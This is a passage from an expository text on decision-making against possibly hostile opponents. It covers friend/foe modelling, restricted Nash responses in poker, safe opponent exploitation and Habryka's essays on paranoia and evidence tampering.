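In Ismail's game with the option to opt out, Alfa gives up an expected 3 under maximin because Beta could cost him a cent by opting out. One remedy is to add what the opponent would lose by not choosing her best reply to the agent's payoff before taking the minimum. If Alfa plays A half the time, Beta expects 7 from her best reply, so she would lose 7 by opting out. Her opting out now scores 6.99 for Alfa, while her best reply, which loses her nothing, scores 3. The minimum is therefore 3, compared with 0 if Alfa opts out, so he stays in.

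Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, build a similar cost into a general model. The environment has a usual behaviour Q and can shift to some other distribution P after learning about the agent's strategy. The further P is from Q, the more the shift costs. They measure the distance by relative entropy D(P‖Q), which is zero when the two are the same. A number β describes the environment's attitude, and it is negative for a hostile one. The agent's payoff, adjusted for the cost, is:

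V = min over P of E_P[u] + D(P‖Q)/|β|

The hostile environment gives each outcome z a probability proportional to Q(z) × e^(βu(z)), so it makes good outcomes rarer without ruling them out. When β is near zero, the probabilities stay close to Q, and when β is very negative, the formula approaches the ordinary worst case.

Suppose the agent openly bets $1 on one of two colours that are usually equally likely. Her chance of winning drops from 50% to 27% at β = −1 and to 12% at β = −2. V is 38 cents at β = −1, though, because it includes 11 cents that the opponent spent on changing the odds. If he can foresee her bet, she should use the model to predict what he will do and then count only the 27 cents she expects to receive.

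In *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, Mass narrows the worst case by ruling out moves that a rational opponent wouldn't make. The agent first removes every action that isn't a best reply to any belief the player choosing it could reasonably hold, and repeats this until she can't remove any more. She then applies maxmin expected utility (MEU) to the remaining strategies, which game theorists call rationalizable.

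Mass illustrates the rule with a sender who leaves a package at A, B or C and a receiver who must send one or two drivers to look for it. Say both gain $10 if a driver finds it, and the receiver pays $3 for each driver she sends to A or B and $20 for one she sends to C. Under plain maximin she sends one driver to A or B and may lose $3, since sending drivers to both would lose her $6 if the package were at C. But sending a driver to C would lose her $10 even if the package were there. The sender knows this, so he won't leave it at C. Once she excludes C, sending drivers to both A and B guarantees her $4.

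Mass's main application is the first-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays what she bid. Plain maximin doesn't help a bidder, because a rival might outbid any price worth paying. Suppose each of two bidders has a 40% chance of valuing the item at nothing and a 60% chance of valuing it at $100. Ties go to whoever values it more. A bidder who values it at $100 can expect $40 by bidding zero, since she wins if her rival doesn't want it. She would never bid more than $60, even to win for certain. A cautious bidder assumes that a rival who wants the item will bid the full $60, so she gives up on beating him and bids zero.

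Mass finds that when there are more possible valuations, each cautious bidder assumes her rivals bid the most that is rational for them, and tries to beat only those who value the item less than she does. The person who values it most still wins. However, in the two-bidder example, if both want the item and both follow the rule, they both bid zero because they are guarding against a $60 bid that neither would make. Either could have won for certain by bidding one cent.

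The rule also requires the agent to know what the other side wants, and the agent is unsure of this when the other side may be hostile. The rule doesn't help Alfa, because opting out is a best reply for Beta if she expects him to opt out. In the cup game it rules out no hiding place, since each one is a best reply to some belief about the chooser.

### Acting on a model of the opponent

When two players meet repeatedly, the agent can build a model from what her opponent has done. She then has to decide how far to trust it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give a method that they call a restricted Nash response:

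- Estimate the opponent's strategy, M, from a record of his play.
- Set up a modified game in which he must follow M with probability p and can otherwise do as he likes.
- Find an equilibrium of this game, and play the agent's side of it in the real one.

Suppose the opponent follows the agent's model of it with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. At p = 1 the agent's best strategy is the best response to the model, and at p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. This is the same problem as the unknown urn with q = 1 − p, because the free opponent does whatever hurts the agent most.

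Johanson and colleagues prove that the method also solves the restricted Bayes problem. Let r be the restricted response and ε its exploitability. Then no policy with exploitability of ε or less does better against M:

- The free opponent holds r to v − ε, so r earns p × u(r, M) + (1 − p)(v − ε) overall.
- Any other policy a with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against the same free opponent. Overall, it earns at least p × u(a, M) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
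- Since r is a best reply to the mixture, a can't earn more than r overall. So u(a, M) is no higher than u(r, M).

An agent who picks a probability of hostility therefore implicitly picks an allowance too. In 2004, McCracken and Bowling proposed setting the allowance directly, but they could compute the answer only for rock-paper-scissors.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They modelled seven programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and played the responses against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

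| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium play against it | Best response against it | Best response, average against all eight | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

Near-equilibrium play averaged 56 against all eight opponents. The restricted responses did far better than the best responses when the model was wrong, but the averages over all eight obscure how much they lost relative to near-equilibrium play. Against the seven opponents other than A60, the restricted response to A60 averaged 7, compared with 51 for near-equilibrium play and −472 for the best response to A60. If those seven are equally likely, near-equilibrium play does best on average when the chance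 of facing A60 is below about 8%, the restricted response does best between about 8% and 23%, and the best response does best above that.

The middle option is useful in poker because a player who starts from a best response can remove most of her exploitability while giving up little of what she expects to win if her model of the opponent is right. This isn't possible in the cup game against a hider who tosses a coin, where each cent a player adds to her worst-case result lowers her expected winnings by a cent.

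Johanson and colleagues also had a learning algorithm choose among four responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs that they hadn't modelled, the restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play did, while the best responses did poorly. Bowling, Johanson and two colleagues essentially solved this version of poker in 2015, so for poker these results are now only of historical interest. But the method only requires the opposing programs to be predictable in some way, not weak.

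### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose to an opponent who departs from the model. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, remove this risk on average by having the agent gamble only with winnings that her opponent's mistakes have already given her. She keeps a budget k, which starts at zero. In each round:

- She plays the policy that does best against her model of him, among those with an exploitability of at most k.
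- She sees what he did and works out what her policy earns on average against it. She adds this to k and subtracts v.

The total k is her expected winnings minus v for every round played. She never risks more than k, so k never falls below zero, and her expected winnings average at least v per round however the hider plays. She has to count expected winnings, not actual ones. If she finds the $3 prize while playing her maximin policy, she has been lucky, and the hider hasn't made a mistake that would let her safely risk more.

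The method works only if the opponent can make what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, moves that earn the agent more than v even when she plays safe. The original cup game has none, because her maximin policy earns 75 cents wherever he hides the prize, so her budget k stays at zero. Suppose he could also leave the prize in the open, where she collects $2 whichever cup she lifts. If he does this once, k rises to $1.25, which is enough for her to lift the right cup in the next round. If he has hidden the prize under the left cup, k falls to 50 cents, and she must then lift the left cup at least a quarter of the time.

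*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes an earlier conjecture that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved it, though only for games with gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) removes the need for gifts by allowing a small loss. In games where v is zero, its method loses at most a fixed amount on average, however many rounds there are, and its winnings against an exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The chooser could use it in the cup game if she paid 75 cents a round to play, which would make v zero.

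The method requires a minimax strategy that plays each action some of the time. The agent sees only the result of the action she took, so if safe play never included some action, she would have to depart from safe play to find out what that action earned. In the cup game, safe play already has her lift each cup some of the time, so she can learn about the hider without departing from it.

In large games even the safe policy is only approximate, so researchers have changed the benchmark. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* requires the agent to do no worse than the worst case of her starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, partly to guard against opponents who mislead the agent about how they play. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026),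 the agent starts with a policy of known security level, and every later policy, including those used only to gather information, must stay within ρ of that level. This limits the loss per round but not the total, so an allowance of one cent per round could cost her $100 over 10,000 rounds.

Other work narrows the set of opponents that the agent considers. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a set of strategies that very probably contains the opponent's real one, and guards against the worst of them. She is close to an MEU agent whose set of priors shrinks as she learns, and her expected payoff is above the minimax level with high probability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) instead uses records of play to propose restricted responses, and checks the exact worst case of each before the agent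 uses it. A bad model can then make her miss potential winnings, but it can't reduce her guaranteed payoff by more than she has agreed to risk.

Bad models of opponents are common. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show his cards, so which of his hands go unseen depends on what he held. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, finds that existing methods may never arrive at the opponent's real strategy, even if he never changes it.

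An agent can also prepare several policies in advance and learn which to use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, study attackers who distort what a trained AI system observes. Training for the strongest attack makes such a system overcautious when the attack is weak or absent. Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always come close to the best policy in hindsight if it has to compete with every possible policy. They therefore train a small set of N policies, none of which is worse than a mixture of the others against every attacker. The system then chooses among them much as the randomised forecaster chose among her rules. After T episodes its average shortfall from the best of the N is at most:

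2H√(N ln N / T)

With four policies and 10,000 episodes, the limit is about 5% of H, the most the agent can earn in an episode. In simulated robot tasks, this approach did better than worst-case training both with and without attacks.

### Telling a friend from an enemy

Ortega and Legg suggest recognising hostility by whether the environment reacts to the agent's private strategy. They imagine machines with two levers. In each round, a machine secretly puts a reward behind one lever, and the agent wins it if she pulls that one. By default, the machines put the reward behind the first lever 40% of the time and the second 60%. The agent chooses by coin toss for 1,000 rounds, then plays another 1,000, pulling the first lever 500 times in a row and then the second 500 times. The table shows the results of their formula for four machines.

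| Machine | β | Wins when she tosses a coin | Wins when she is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 13% |

She can't tell the machines apart while she randomises, because they have nothing to react to. A maximin player always randomises, so she would never discover that a machine was friendly and that she could win 72% of the time by being predictable. To find out, she has to play predictably and risk being exploited. Over 100 predictable rounds, she would win about 28 times against the hostile machine, while her chance of winning 35 or fewer against an indifferent one is less than 1%. She can therefore learn a lot from a short test at low stakes.

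A patient enemy could pass the test by not reacting until the stakes rose. He would have to give up the profit he could have made from the agent in the meantime, and a longer test would make him give up more, but he might still gain overall if the final bet were large enough. *Modeling Friends and Foes* tests for a reaction to the agent's strategy, but a suspicious person may make the opposite mistake and see intentions where there are none. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) simulates players who reason about each other to different depths. Deep reasoning protects a player from deception when it matches the opponent she faces, but otherwise it can lead her to believe that others mean her harm when they don't.

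### Opponents who control the evidence

Tests are less useful if the opponent can tamper with them. Habryka (2025), in *Paranoia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts with a buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones. She could hire an inspector, but the seller may also own the inspection firm, and the company that certifies inspectors. Habryka thinks people respond to such opponents in three main ways, all of which can look insane from outside:

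- They ignore information that an opponent could have shaped, as courts do when they keep evidence from juries.
- They remove people they suspect, at the risk of punishing the innocent. His example is the loyalty screening of US officials that began in 1947, when there were real spies to find.
- They become unpredictable.

The essay's evidence is anecdotal, but the first response would have protected the voter from the unreadable report. However, she would also have thrown away honest reports.

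In a follow-up post, *Diagonalization*, Habryka connects the three responses to what a stronger opponent has to do. The opponent must learn how the agent works, predict her behaviour, and find something to show her that produces the behaviour he wants. Habryka concludes that if the opponent can predict everything she does, she can do little better than minimax.

A commenter on the post objected that acting erratically, unlike randomising from a hidden source, helps only if the opponent understands the agent imperfectly. Otherwise, her surprising move may be the one he was trying to provoke. The commenter suggested that an agent facing a much better predictor should stick to a fixed procedure and do as few unusual things as possible, so that the opponent has fewer actions to steer her towards.

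Habryka grants that some of the best defences, such as independent auditors, don't fit his three categories. They work by lowering q, the probability that the other side is hostile, and they don't have to be very reliable to help. Suppose the filler of an urn is hostile with probability 20%, and the agent will accept a 10% premium only if q is below 1/11. She hires an inspector who approves every honest urn and rejects every rigged one, unless he works for the filler. If he approves the urn, she should accept as long as the chance of hiring a corrupt inspector was below 40%. His approval is therefore good enough if the filler has bribed three inspectors in ten and she picked one of the ten at random, but it is worthless if the filler could steer her to one of the three.
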